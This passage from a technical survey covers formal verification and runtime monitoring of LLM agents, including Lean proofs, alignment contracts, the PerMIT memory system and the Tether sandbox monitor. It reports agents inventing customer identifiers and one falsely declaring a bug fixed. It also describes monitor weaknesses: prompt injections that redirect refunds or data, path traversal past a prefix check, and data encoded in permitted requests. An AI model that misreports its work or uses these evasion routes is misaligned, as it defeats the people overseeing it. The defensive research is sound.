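| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Without a verifier, fewer than 5% of runs were both safe and complete, and adding the verifier left that share unchanged or raised it. The share of completed tasks hardly changed. Among runs without tool errors, 18.7% of those in which the verifier rejected a call succeeded, compared with 21.3% of the others. The clearest drawback is that agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because they also had a separate planning step.

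The verifier did little for safety, largely because it missed most invented identifiers, which were involved in over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the retail tasks. In one run without a verifier, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup returned an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The verifier was the same LLM with a different prompt, and Sah and colleagues found that it had trouble determining where an identifier came from. The harness also ran the last proposal after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 runs. The interception rate of 94.1% probably leaves out many of the violations counted in the later audit, because nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successful retail runs contained a violation that had gone through.

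Agent-C differs in this respect because a solver checks each proposed call against the recorded trace and the stored data, and a call that still violates a requirement on the last attempt doesn't run. The strength of the LLMs can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both LLMs that Sah and colleagues used, and Agent-C still raised its retail utility from 11.3% to 42.1%. But the two studies also used different LLMs to play the customer and counted different things as violations. The rule behind R1 requires a lookup that returns the order's owner, but it doesn't require the customer to have supplied the email address. If the LLM invented an address that happened to be the owner's, Agent-C would accept the call, while the audit would count a violation. Sah and colleagues propose closing this gap by checking in code that every identifier has appeared earlier in the session.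 The shop could add this rule to its monitor.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports another case in which deterministic checks before execution improved both safety and task success. The paper attributes the higher task success to blocking some forbidden calls that would silently corrupt the stored data and leave the agent unable to complete the task. Preventing such calls will raise an agent's score on benchmarks like τ-bench, which are scored on the final state of the database. No experiment has yet replaced an LLM verifier with a solver while keeping the agent's LLM, the simulated customer and the rules the same.

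The evidence is thin on both sides. Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their review, but they note that it rests on a single study with a moderate risk of bias and needs independent replication. They graded the certainty of the field's main claims using GRADE, a system developed in medicine. Most of the claims received the lowest grade, which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. Of the 38 studies, they rated six at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk, and the other six made no empirical claim to rate. They finished their search in May 2026, before AgentLTL and *Reason Less, Verify More* appeared.

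Dantas and colleagues also write that runtime monitoring gives guarantees only over single steps or short horizons. This is true of many existing systems, but not of monitors in general. The monitor for R2 keeps a record of a refund however many steps ago it happened, but it can't ensure that a long task ends well.

### Unseen runs and unproved code

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) presents runtime monitoring as a practical alternative when proving properties of all an agent's possible behaviour is intractable. However, monitoring reveals a problem only when a run reaches it. Suppose Ana has closed the account she paid from. The fourth rule then forbids every refund that could reach her, and the monitor will correctly reject each attempt. The shop learns about this problem when Ana complains, whereas a model checker could have found it in the design.

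The same paper recommends enforcing important invariants outside the LLM, in a smaller trusted mechanism. Its small size makes the mechanism easier to trust, but its code can still be wrong. The theorem of Kamath and colleagues covers their algorithm, but not the program that implements it, the functions that read the stored data, or the solver. A small mistake in any of these can make a correct rule fail. For example, if the monitor compares order numbers as text and the payment tool converts them to integers, the monitor will treat "1042" and "01042" as different orders while the payment tool treats them as the same one. The monitor would then approve a second refund for that order without logging a violation.

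## Proofs about a system with an LLM inside

A monitor for R2 takes only a few lines of code, and a proof assistant can show that they enforce the rule on every run, including untested ones. The proof has to account for the LLM, whose output determines which calls the monitor receives. Some researchers assume nothing about that output, while others assume that the LLM carries out each step correctly. The two assumptions lead to very different guarantees.

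### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, just as "list of strings" is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. People rarely write the whole expression by hand. They use tactics, which are small programs that construct parts of it. For example, `simp` simplifies a claim, and `induction` splits one into a first case and a next step. Lean's kernel then checks that the finished expression has the right type, so a faulty tactic can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

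A user can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one Lean adds when a gap in a proof is marked `sorry`. This list is worth reading for a theorem about an agent because it may include an assumption about the LLM.

Lean has no built-in temporal logic, so a library has to define one. In LeanLTL, Vin and colleagues define a trace as a non-empty sequence of states, finite or infinite, and a formula as the set of traces that satisfy it. They prove in Lean that LTL and LTLf formulas translate into these definitions without changing which traces satisfy them. The 2025 version has no operators for the past, so R1 can't use `O ident`. The developer would instead add a field `identified` to the state, have the harness set it after a successful lookup, and write R1 as `G(read → identified)`.

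One can prove `G φ` with the library's induction rule by showing that φ holds at position 0 and that whenever it holds at one position, it also holds at the next. In an example by Vin and colleagues, a number n starts at 5 and is squared at every step, and the claim is `G(5 ≤ n)`. The base case is 5 ≤ 5, and the induction step is to show that 5 ≤ n implies 5 ≤ n². A set of simplification rules called `push_ltl` turns the temporal operators into ordinary statements about positions, and a standard Lean tactic for arithmetic proves the inequality. In a larger example, they prove the liveness property that each of two traffic lights turns green infinitely often, given assumptions about how cars arrive and leave.

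### R2 for every possible output

A monitor for R2 needs neither the library nor a temporal operator, because it keeps a log of refunds and the rule says that no order appears in the log twice:

```lean
inductive Call
  | pay (order : Nat)
  | other

def step (paid : List Nat) : Call → List Nat
  | .pay o => if o ∈ paid then paid else o :: paid
  | .other => paid

def run (parse : String → Call) : List String → List Nat
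  | []           => []
  | out :: older => step (run parse older) (parse out)

theorem step_ok (paid : List Nat) (c : Call) (h : paid.Nodup) :
    (step paid c).Nodup := by
  cases c with
  | other => exact h
  | pay o => by_cases m : o ∈ paid <;> simp [step, m, h]

theorem r2 (parse : String → Call) (outputs : List String) :
    (run parse outputs).Nodup := by
  induction outputs with
  | nil => simp [run]
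  | cons out older ih => exact step_ok _ _ ih
```

`step` is the monitor. It takes the log `paid` and one proposed call, and returns the new log. If the call is a refund, the monitor does nothing when the order is already in the log, and otherwise pays the refund and adds the order. `other` stands for anything else the LLM might write, such as a lookup or a greeting. `run` applies `step` to all the LLM's outputs, listed newest first. In Lean, `Nodup` means that a list has no duplicates.

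The proof of `r2` uses induction over the outputs. Before the first output, the log is empty, so it has no duplicates. Suppose the log has no duplicates after some number of outputs, and another output arrives. If the output isn't a refund, or if it repeats an earlier refund, the log doesn't change. If it is a refund for an order that isn't in the log, the monitor adds that order to the log, which still has no duplicates. `step_ok` proves all three cases.

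The LLM appears in the theorem only as `outputs`, which may be any list of strings. The proof makes the arbitrary-output assumption, which treats the LLM as able to return any value of its output type. The theorem therefore covers whatever a particular LLM writes, even after a customer has tricked it. Users of deductive verifiers call this assumption "havoc", and containment verification applies it to the code of a harness.

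The theorem also holds for any function `parse`. A parser that reads 1042 as 1024 will refund the wrong order, but it can't cause any order to be refunded twice. The theorem would also hold for a monitor that never pays. To rule that out, one can prove that `step paid (.pay o)` equals `o :: paid` whenever `o` isn't in `paid`. The proof takes one line with `simp`.

### Contracts for an agent's effects

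A shop with many rules would need a new proof for each one. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a single theorem about a whole class of rules. Their agents have the owner's permission to look for security holes in a website. Such an agent has to launch attacks, so the rules have to state which targets and methods the owner has authorised rather than forbid attacks altogether.

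In their example, a client allows the agent to test all subdomains of example.com, with at most 10,000 requests that only retrieve data. A contract has eight parts:

| Part | What it states | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Which targets are in scope | Addresses of the client's subdomains |
| E_allow | Which kinds of effect are allowed | GET and HEAD requests |
| E_forbid | Which kinds are forbidden, even if E_allow includes them | All file operations and new processes |
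| Res | Which resources have a limit | Requests |
| cost | How much of a resource an event uses | 1 per request |
| B | The limit for each resource | 10,000 |
| flows | Which data an event sends where | As the tool declares |
| D | Which data may go to which destination | Vulnerability reports to the client's dashboard |

An event records the kind of effect, its parameters, the time and the agent responsible. An event e is admissible after a trace τ if it passes five tests: its target is in S, E_allow includes it, E_forbid doesn't, D permits everything in flows(e), and for every resource r in Res,

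cost_r(e) + (the sum of cost_r over the events in τ) ≤ B(r).

A trace satisfies the contract if every event in it is admissible after the events before it. Suppose a page on the client's site redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The request that led to the redirect was admissible, but following the redirect is not, because the new address belongs to a different domain. If a hidden instruction on a page makes the LLM try to send its findings to evil.com, that request also fails the scope test, even if the monitor doesn't recognise the instruction as an attack.

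R2 fits this format if every order is a resource with a limit of 1 and a refund costs 1, although Res must be a finite list. R1 doesn't fit, because it needs an identification to make a previously inadmissible read admissible. In this format, only the budget test depends on earlier events, and since costs are never negative, earlier events can only reduce what is admissible. The harness could attach "owner identified" to the event as a parameter, but then the theorem assumes that the harness computed it correctly. David and colleagues suggest the same approach for disclosure rules that depend on history.

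The monitor allows an event if it is admissible after the events already allowed, and otherwise blocks it. For any finite sequence P of proposed events, let Run_C(P) be the sequence of events the monitor allows. The soundness theorem is that Run_C(P) satisfies the contract C for every P. The proof is the induction used for R2. The empty trace satisfies C, a blocked event leaves the trace unchanged, and an allowed event has passed the five tests that the definition of satisfaction requires.

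The theorem is easy to prove because the monitor checks exactly the property the theorem states. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that its assumptions hold: every real effect must produce a correct event, the monitor must receive that event before the effect occurs and be able to stop it (complete mediation), and `flows` must list every disclosure the contract is meant to control. David and colleagues call the requirement for the monitor to mediate every effect the "Effect Observability Assumption", and leave it to whoever deploys the system to meet it.

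Two further theorems help with combining rules. If one contract is at least as strict as another in every part and uses the same costs and flows, any trace that satisfies the stricter contract satisfies the other. The shop could therefore tighten its rules without checking again that they meet the payment provider's. Merging two contracts produces one that enforces both, but only if they track the same resources. The merged contract takes its list of resources from the first, so it would silently drop a limit that exists only in the second.

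### What contracts cannot enforce

If the agent installs new tools while it works, the shop may want to check each one in advance. No program can decide for every possible tool whether it will ever attempt a forbidden effect. For any program M, one can build a tool that simulates M and attempts a forbidden effect if and only if M halts. A program that could recognise every harmless tool could therefore decide whether any given M halts, which is impossible. The monitor avoids this problem by checking each effect when a tool attempts it. The soundness theorem no longer applies if a tool can act without going through the monitor.

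The monitor also cannot enforce a rule about something its events don't record. It cannot distinguish two requests of the same size to the same permitted server, even if one contains an encoded stolen password. The timing of requests can also carry information, but the contract language has no condition on timing.

Lean has checked the soundness theorem, the two theorems about combining contracts, and the result that software can always decide whether an event is admissible. It has checked much less of the results about limits. The Lean version of the theorem about new tools assumes a reduction from an undecidable problem, and the construction with M is only in the text. Another theorem is that a monitor can enforce a property exactly when the property depends only on what the monitor observes and every violation has a finite bad prefix. The Lean version assumes both directions of this equivalence,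 so Lean has confirmed only that two implications make an equivalence. David and colleagues disclose these assumptions and describe the results as schemas.

The safety result is also weaker than it sounds. It states that if a finite trace violates the contract, some prefix of it does too. This is true of any property, because every trace is a prefix of itself. Contracts are still safety properties, because whether an event is admissible depends only on the events before it, so no later event can repair a violation.

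### Comparing two runs of an agent with memory

R2 concerns single runs, but some requirements compare two runs. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes between conversations, and one note comes from a supplier's web page that contains the hidden instruction "send camera refunds to account 9931". The shop wants the agent to behave as it would have without the instruction. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of this kind in *PerMIT*.

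PerMIT is a memory system that treats content as trusted only if the user typed it or if the user or a designated verifier has confirmed it. The LLM that chooses the actions receives untrusted notes only as handles, which are labels that refer to a note without revealing its text. A second LLM, which has no tools, searches the notes. To use the text behind a handle, the agent has to send it through a gate, which displays the exact text and its source and prompts for approval.

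The theorem compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start with the same trusted content and history and have the same typed input, random choices, schedule and number of steps. The untrusted content can differ in any way. DT is everything the gate displays, along with the decisions made there, and Beh is the agent's sequence of memory operations, tool calls and replies. Then:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

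The hidden instruction can therefore change what the agent does only if it also changes something at the gate, where someone could notice it. This property is noninterference with an exception for what passes through the gate.

The proof follows both runs side by side. As long as the LLM has received the same input in both, it produces the same next operation. An operation that displays nothing returns only a handle, a fixed message or trusted text, so the LLM's input still matches across the runs. If the operation does display something, the gate showed the same text and received the same decision in both runs, because their transcripts are equal.

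The assumption about the LLM is slightly stronger than in the proof of R2. The LLM may follow any strategy, but it must follow the same one in both runs. If it could return anything in each run independently, the two runs might not agree. Both runs also use the same random choices, since an LLM could otherwise answer the same message differently in each.

Jiang and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, within a single run, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool was either typed exactly by the user or approved at the gate, character for character, for that tool. The approval isn't tied to a purpose, so if a customer approves an account number for one refund, the agent can reuse it for another without asking. The proofs also don't show that people or LLMs make good decisions at the gate, which has to be tested. When an LLM did the checking, Jiang and colleagues observed no successful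 attacks on a benchmark of poisoned memories.

Lean has checked both theorems for a single user. The proofs reportedly depend on only two of Lean's standard axioms and have no gaps. Some extensions, such as approving many items at once within a full run, and the whole protocol for sharing memory between users have only written proofs. The Lean files are available only on request, so most readers have to take the Lean results on trust for now.

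### Assuming that each step succeeds

The arbitrary-output assumption can't support a proof that the agent does its job, because an LLM that may return anything may return nonsense. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes a much stronger assumption. It verifies workflows, which are plans that divide a task into steps, each with an English instruction. A refund workflow might have four steps: identify the customer, read the order, decide whether to refund, and pay. The paper's Lean library checks a workflow in three layers.

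The first layer checks the structure and ignores what the LLM does. For example, it flags a step that reads a variable no earlier step has written.

The second layer gives each step a precondition and a postcondition. An LLM derives them from the English instructions, and Lean checks that the earlier steps establish each precondition. In one faulty workflow, a step requires the fields `passages` and `summary`, but the previous step produces only a list called `snippets`. Other conditions concern the information available to a step. A bug-fixing workflow fails such a condition because its verification step needs details from earlier steps, but the workflow runs every step without access to the conversation so far.

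To get from preconditions to postconditions, Wang and colleagues use an assumption they call LLMExec. With slightly simplified names, it reads:

∀ sᵢ ∈ S, ∀ Π, Π ⊨ preᵢ ⇒ ∃ Π′ = LLM(vᵢ, Π) ∧ Π′ ⊨ postᵢ

Here sᵢ is a step, vᵢ is its node in the workflow, Π and Π′ are the sets of facts before and after the step, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The formula means that if the precondition holds, the LLM *can* produce a result that satisfies the postcondition, not that it will. An LLM samples its output, so the same step has many possible results, and the formula is true even if only one of them is good. Even if each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed in only about 60% of runs.

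In Lean, the assumption is an axiom, which in shortened form reads:

```lean
axiom llmExec (node) (env) (h : node.precond env) :
  ∃ env', node.postcond env env'
```

The LLM no longer appears in the statement. The axiom guarantees only that *some* situation `env'` satisfies the postcondition, regardless of how it came about. It also applies to every definable step, including one whose postcondition is `False`. As printed, the axiom therefore appears to be contradictory, and Lean can derive any theorem from a contradiction. The verdicts on workflows are probably unaffected, since they come from comparing what a step needs with what earlier steps provide. But a theorem that used the axiom would establish nothing unless the axiom were restricted to steps whose postconditions can be met.

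A good result is possible but not guaranteed, so the third layer checks actual runs. Lean or a Python program tests the postconditions that have a precise definition, and an LLM judges the rest. In the workflows Wang and colleagues tested, 1,302 of the 1,460 postconditions had a precise definition. In one run, an agent declared a bug fixed while some tests still failed, and the third layer traced the failure to the verification step. This layer can detect that the LLM broke an assumption only after it has happened.

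The second method would be a poor choice for R1. The postcondition of the step "identify the customer" would be that the agent knows who owns the order, so the proof would assume what a dishonest customer tries to prevent. The method is more useful for requirements that no harness can enforce, such as ensuring that the LLM has the whole order available when it decides on a refund.

### What the Lean4Agent experiments show

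Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows, and for each of two task sets they picked three that passed the second layer and three that failed it. Five LLMs then ran them on 50 difficult programming problems and 100 questions about research papers. On the programming problems, the workflows that passed solved 58.27% and those that failed solved 43.47%. On the questions, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%.

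Agents using workflows that Lean had accepted solved only 58.27% of the problems, so "verified" here does not mean that an agent will solve the problem. Passing the check was associated with better results, but the workflows that passed may also have been better in other respects. Wang and colleagues observed that the passing workflows tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables. Six workflows per task set is also a very small sample, however many problems each one attempts.

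Many of the conditions are advice about how to do a particular task well. One condition for the paper questions, for example, requires the agent to judge all the answer options consistently. When Wang and colleagues removed the conditions on a workflow as a whole, 8 of the 40 workflows for these questions failed, instead of 21. Part of the benefit may therefore come from good advice, which doesn't require Lean.

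Repairs to two of the failing workflows are better evidence that the defects themselves matter. In the bug-fixing workflow, Wang and colleagues let every step see the conversation so far, and the share of problems solved rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. In the other, the final step had received the verdict on each answer option without the reasons. Passing the reasons along raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%. Each repair changed only a few lines, so the defect that Lean had reported probably caused the earlier low scores.

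They also built a program that uses failed runs to rewrite a workflow and then tries the same problem again. It solved an additional 7.47% of the programming problems on average. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt alone, because the LLMs sample their answers. Wang and colleagues don't report how many problems a plain retry would solve. On paper questions that were first answered wrong, rewriting with the help of the third layer solved about seven percentage points more than rewriting by an LLM alone. That comparison is fairer, but it used only 20 questions.

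### A proof for each action

All the proofs described so far are finished before the agent starts. In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie and Rashi (2026) propose a system for banks that requires a new proof for every action. Compliance officers write rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the day's available capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translates the rules into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, a program generates the mathematical claim that the trade obeys the rules, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean accepts a proof of that claim.

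Proving each action adds little when the rule is simple. For example, if a refund of 80 dollars must not exceed an order's price of 95 dollars, the claim is `80 ≤ 95`, which ordinary code can check with a comparison. R2 needed Lean only once, for its proof, and afterwards the monitor just looks up an order in its log. A proof for each action could be worthwhile if the rule is too complicated to evaluate directly, or if an auditor wants a certificate to check later.

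In those harder cases, a person or program has to find the proof, since the kernel only checks it. If the search fails, the system labels the action "refuted" and blocks it, even though a failed search doesn't show that the action breaks a rule. Speed is also uncertain. Rashie and Rashi cite an average of 5 microseconds, but this is Amazon's figure for evaluating a Lean description of its access-control language Cedar on a test input, not for finding or checking a proof about a trade. The paper contains no measurements of its own.

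The guarantee also doesn't cover the translation into Lean. If Aristotle turns "available capital" into the capital the firm had at the start of the day, the rule compiles and the proofs are valid, but the agent can trade with money it has already spent. Lean's error messages help Aristotle repair a faulty proof, but they don't show when a valid rule has the wrong meaning. Rashie and Rashi name the translation as the main weakness and describe how an attacker could use it. A hidden instruction might make Aristotle translate a forbidden action as a permitted one, and the kernel would then accept a correct proof about the wrong action. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's promise of a system "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

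As a defence, Rashie and Rashi suggest using a fixed table to assign each term in the rules to one Lean symbol, removing outside text before the translation, and running the system in a sandbox, which isolates code from the rest of the computer. A sandbox can contain malicious code, but it can't stop a payment that the system has approved, because approved payments are meant to go through.

The rules change rarely, so people can secure their Lean translations by testing them with example traces and mutants before using them. The actions are harder to secure because they arrive all day and attackers write some of the text that prompts them. But the shop can translate actions without an LLM, because a tool call already has a name and typed arguments that a few lines of ordinary code can copy into the claim.

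## From a proved model to running code

The theorem `r2` is about two Lean functions, `step` and `run`, so it doesn't apply to the shop's harness if that harness is a Python program. A developer who rewrites `step` in Python might forget to add a paid order to the log, and the shop would then pay twice even though the theorem is still true. To extend the guarantee to the program, one has to show that the program does only what the formal model allows.

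### Refinement by forward simulation

A concrete system refines an abstract one if the abstract system allows every behaviour of the concrete one. The usual way to prove this is forward simulation, which matches the two systems step by step. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) defines a version for agents. In each step, the LLM proposes an action a, and the system moves from state s to state s′ and emits an event e, its effect on the outside world. If the system rejects the action, e is an event with no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable.

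Let M be the abstract system and I the implementation. I refines M if there is a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events that meet these conditions:

- Start: the initial states of M and I are related by R.
- Step: if s_M and s_I are related and I goes from s_I to s_I′ with action a and event e_I, then M can go from s_M to some s_M′ with the same action a and an event e_M, such that R relates s_M′ to s_I′ and Q relates e_M to e_I.
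- Safety: whenever two steps match in this way, Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′) implies Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′).

For R2, the state of M could be the set of refunded orders. M may reject any refund and must reject one for an order already in the set. The implementation stores each order's status in a database table. R relates a set to a table if the set contains exactly the orders with the status "refunded". Q relates a payment in M to a request from the harness to the payment provider for the same order, and relates "no effect" to "no effect". Π_M forbids paying an order in the set, and Π_I forbids paying an order whose status is "refunded".

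The theorem is that if M satisfies Π_M at every step, whatever actions the LLM proposes, then I satisfies Π_I at every step. The proof is by induction and requires no assumption about how the LLM chooses its actions. For any run of the implementation, the start condition relates the initial state to M's. If the states are still related after some number of steps and the implementation takes another, the step condition supplies a matching step of M that ends in a related state. This builds a run of M with the same actions from the LLM. Every step of that run satisfies Π_M by assumption, and the safety condition then gives Π_I for the corresponding step of the implementation.

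The step condition would expose the double refund if the code checks an order's status and pays in two separate steps. The check has no external effect and doesn't change the table, so M can match it with a stuttering step. If two workers check the same order before either pays, M can match worker A's payment with a step that adds the order to the set. M can then only reject worker B's payment, and Q doesn't relate a rejection to a payment. The developer can't complete the proof until she merges the check and the payment into one step.

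An implementation that rejects every refund also refines M, because M may reject any refund. Forward simulation in this form therefore preserves safety properties but not R3. It doesn't preserve hyperproperties either. Suppose an abstract agent may promise Ana either one-day or two-day delivery, regardless of what Ben has done. This agent satisfies generalized noninterference. An implementation that promises two days exactly when Ben has ordered refines the agent, but its promise reveals to Ana whether Ben has ordered.

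### Routes from proof to program

Even an implementation inside a prover is still a mathematical object. There are three common ways to get a running program from it, or to get it from a running program:

| Route | What the proof is about | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the program from verified source | Source code in a language such as Dafny | The compiler, and the handwritten code that connects the program to the LLM and the tools |
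| Run the proof assistant's own definitions | The functions that run | The proof assistant's compiler or evaluator, and the code that turns real events into inputs |
| Translate existing code into a prover | A translation of the code | The translator, the compiler for the original language, and assumptions about library functions |

Compiled code can be hard to adopt. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers distrust generated code and fear their teams won't be able to maintain it. Companies that adopted one verified cryptographic library commonly kept their own unverified code for choosing between its implementations.

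Running the same definitions that were proved correct requires writing the program in the proof assistant. Slides by the developers of Lean describe how a general-purpose AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, passed its test suite, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. That theorem would also hold for two functions that leave the data unchanged, so the test suite is still needed to check that the program produces the right format. SampCert, a library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, was also proved correct in Lean, but Amazon runs code that a custom program extracts from it, so users have to trust the extractor instead of Lean's compiler.

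### A verified loop for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney take the first route, compilation. They use PocketFlow, an agent framework that its developer describes as 100 lines long. A PocketFlow agent is a graph in which each node does some work and emits an action. The framework's dispatch loop then follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node.

The policy's three rules allow the agent to read only files in its workspace folder, call only tools on a permitted list, and take only a limited number of steps. Moon and Varshney call such rules boundary-enforceable because one can check them from the action, its arguments, the event and the state, without interpreting any text. R1 and R2 would qualify, but a rule against misleading the customer wouldn't.

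In the Dafny code, the LLM is a method without a body:

```dafny
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(c: Constants, v: Variables)
  returns (action: Action)
```

This applies the arbitrary-output assumption to typed actions instead of strings. Dafny accepts the loop only if the policy holds for every possible `Action`. As with `parse` in `r2`, the code that parses the LLM's text can misread a request without invalidating the proof, as long as it returns a value of type `Action`.

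Moon and Varshney prove the forward simulation theorem in Dafny, then show that the loop meets the theorem's conditions, using one lemma for the initial states and another for the steps. The step lemma needs an invariant with extra facts, such as that the length of the recorded history matches the step counter. Dafny then compiles the verified source to Python, where the empty method becomes a call to a small handwritten module that gets the LLM's next action.

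The narrower the list of permitted actions, the stronger the result. If a permitted tool runs arbitrary shell commands, the theorem shows only that the agent called a permitted tool.

### How much of PocketFlow the proof covers

Moon and Varshney describe their work as the first deductive verification of an agent framework. LLMs read PocketFlow's original Python code and write a Dafny version of its dispatch loop, with four kinds of action. Dafny proves that this version satisfies the policy and generates new Python code from it, but it never checks the original code. Moon and Varshney don't state what share of PocketFlow's code the loop makes up, and they don't prove that the new loop behaves like the old one. A developer who installs the ordinary PocketFlow package therefore doesn't get the guarantee.

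The theorem applies to the state machine in Dafny, not to the Python program, as Moon and Varshney acknowledge. To check the compiled program, they ran it on sequences of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence that the compiler preserved the checks, though the paper doesn't report how many sequences they tried. The tests also rely on the program's own record, which wouldn't show a network connection that a node opened without going through the loop. Moon and Varshney assume that this can't happen and recommend a sandbox in case it does.

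The file rule may also have a gap. The published lemma requires each path the agent reads to start with the workspace path. If this is a plain string comparison, `/workspace/../etc/passwd` passes even though it leads outside the workspace. Another part of the program may normalize paths first, but the lemma doesn't require it.

### Specifications written without seeing the code

LLMs wrote both the PocketFlow specification and the proof. This is risky because an LLM with access to the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, and the code would then meet it even if the code had bugs. Moon and Varshney therefore put an information barrier into their pipeline. The LLM that writes the safety property is given a description of the interface and a template for the property, but not the implementation. A later step uses the implementation to build the formal model,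 but it can't change the property.

The barrier controls only what is in the prompt. PocketFlow's source code has been public since 2024, so the LLM may have learned it in training.

Before the final proof attempt, the specification has to pass three gates:

- Resolution: the Dafny files must parse and type-check within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: the pipeline strips the invariant down to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Dafny must reject the result.
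- Discrimination: an LLM adds a plausible modelling error to the proof file. Dafny must reject this version too.

If a gate fails, an LLM may repair the proof file but not the main theorem, and the pipeline tries again.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, once with the barrier and once without. All four runs passed every gate, and Dafny proved everything. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. They designed the barrier to prevent specifications that merely describe the code, but none of the specifications did that even without the barrier, so the experiment doesn't show that the barrier prevents it.

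It did reveal another fault. One agent looks up documents and may read only those on a list. The template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. With the barrier, the LLM recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule "every tool call is on the list" still applied to them. Without the barrier, the LLM detected the missing field and left the tool-call field empty. The rule was then true because there was nothing to check, which Moon and Varshney call silent abstention.

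All three gates missed the fault because they test whether the proof depends on its invariant, not whether each rule in the policy ever applies. The vacuity check for R2, which uses the model checker to test whether the agent ever pays, would catch it. Moon and Varshney propose adding a check of this kind.

### Tether runs a command before allowing it

PocketFlow's policy works on named actions, but many coding agents can run any command in a terminal. The command `python report.py` doesn't show which files the script will read or where it will send them. *Tether*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, describes a monitor for such agents. The monitor runs each command in a disposable sandbox, observes the effects, and then keeps or discards them.

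The sandbox places a temporary layer over the file system, so changes don't reach the real files. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a server. A proxy holds every outgoing network request until the policy has been evaluated on the actions so far. If the policy denies any of those actions, Tether drops the request and discards the temporary layer.

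Tether translates the system calls into eleven abstract actions, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`. The translation is conservative. If a process reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats this as a copy, even if the written data had nothing to do with the file it read. If the process has read several files, Tether treats the new file as containing data from all of them.

The policy works with labels. In the paper's main example, a company's inventory, `data/servers.csv`, is labelled Sensitive and all other files are Public. The agent may upload only Public files to api.github.com. It runs three commands:

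| Command | Abstract action | Decision | Label of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `scratch/report.txt` with `curl` | `uploadNet` | allow | Public |
| `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt` | `copy` | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload `scratch/report.txt` with `curl` | `uploadNet` | deny | Sensitive |

The two uploads are the same command, so a monitor that looks at each command separately can't distinguish them. Tether can, because a copy passes on the label. If σ(f) is the label of file f, then after `copy(src, d)`

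σ(d) = σ(src) ⊔ loc(d),

where loc(d) is a label for the folder that contains d, and ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If the agent copies the inventory through five temporary files first, each copy inherits the label and Tether still blocks the upload.

A temporal rule about past events would have trouble detecting an upload that follows an arbitrary number of copies. In Dogwood, Amazon's monitor for agents, each such rule must spell out the chain of events it looks for. A rule that detects an upload after one copy misses an upload that follows two, and a rule for two copies misses three.

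The agent could also display the inventory and retype it into another file. Tether therefore keeps a label T for everything the LLM has read. Displaying a file raises T to at least the file's label, and any file the agent then writes from memory gets at least the label T. Under the full policy, once T is Sensitive, the agent can't upload anything to an outside server. No action lowers T, so one careless command can restrict the agent for the rest of the run.

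### One policy for running and proving

Tether's policy language is part of Lean, so the monitor evaluates the same definition that the theorems are about. *Agenra* takes this approach too. Developers don't have to retype the policy, which removes the kind of mistake that could invalidate `r2`. The prototype runs the policy in Lean's evaluator. For higher speed, *Tether* suggests writing a second version in a language such as Rust and testing it against the first, as the developers of the access-control language Cedar do.

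Some of the theorems hold for every policy. For example, a denied action never changes a label, and adding a rule that allows an action can't override an existing rule that denies it. Others are about the policy from the experiments, which has 24 rules and many exceptions. One invariant is that data labelled Secret never reaches a server outside the local network. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading Sensitive or untrusted data.

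However, these theorems assume that system calls are translated into the right sequence of abstract actions, and nobody has proved that the translation is correct. The researchers tested it with random workflows, turning each one into abstract actions directly and also into a shell script for Tether to interpret. They also told an LLM to attack the system on ten tasks. At first, 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because the tracer overlooked hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, none succeeded. The fixes didn't change the policy, so the proof about it was already correct when 40% of the attacks were succeeding.

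### What Tether blocked, and what it left out

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some runs contain only an ordinary task, while in others the agent also pursues a harmful one. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, an LLM-based monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, with and without the text of Tether's policy in its instructions:

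| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

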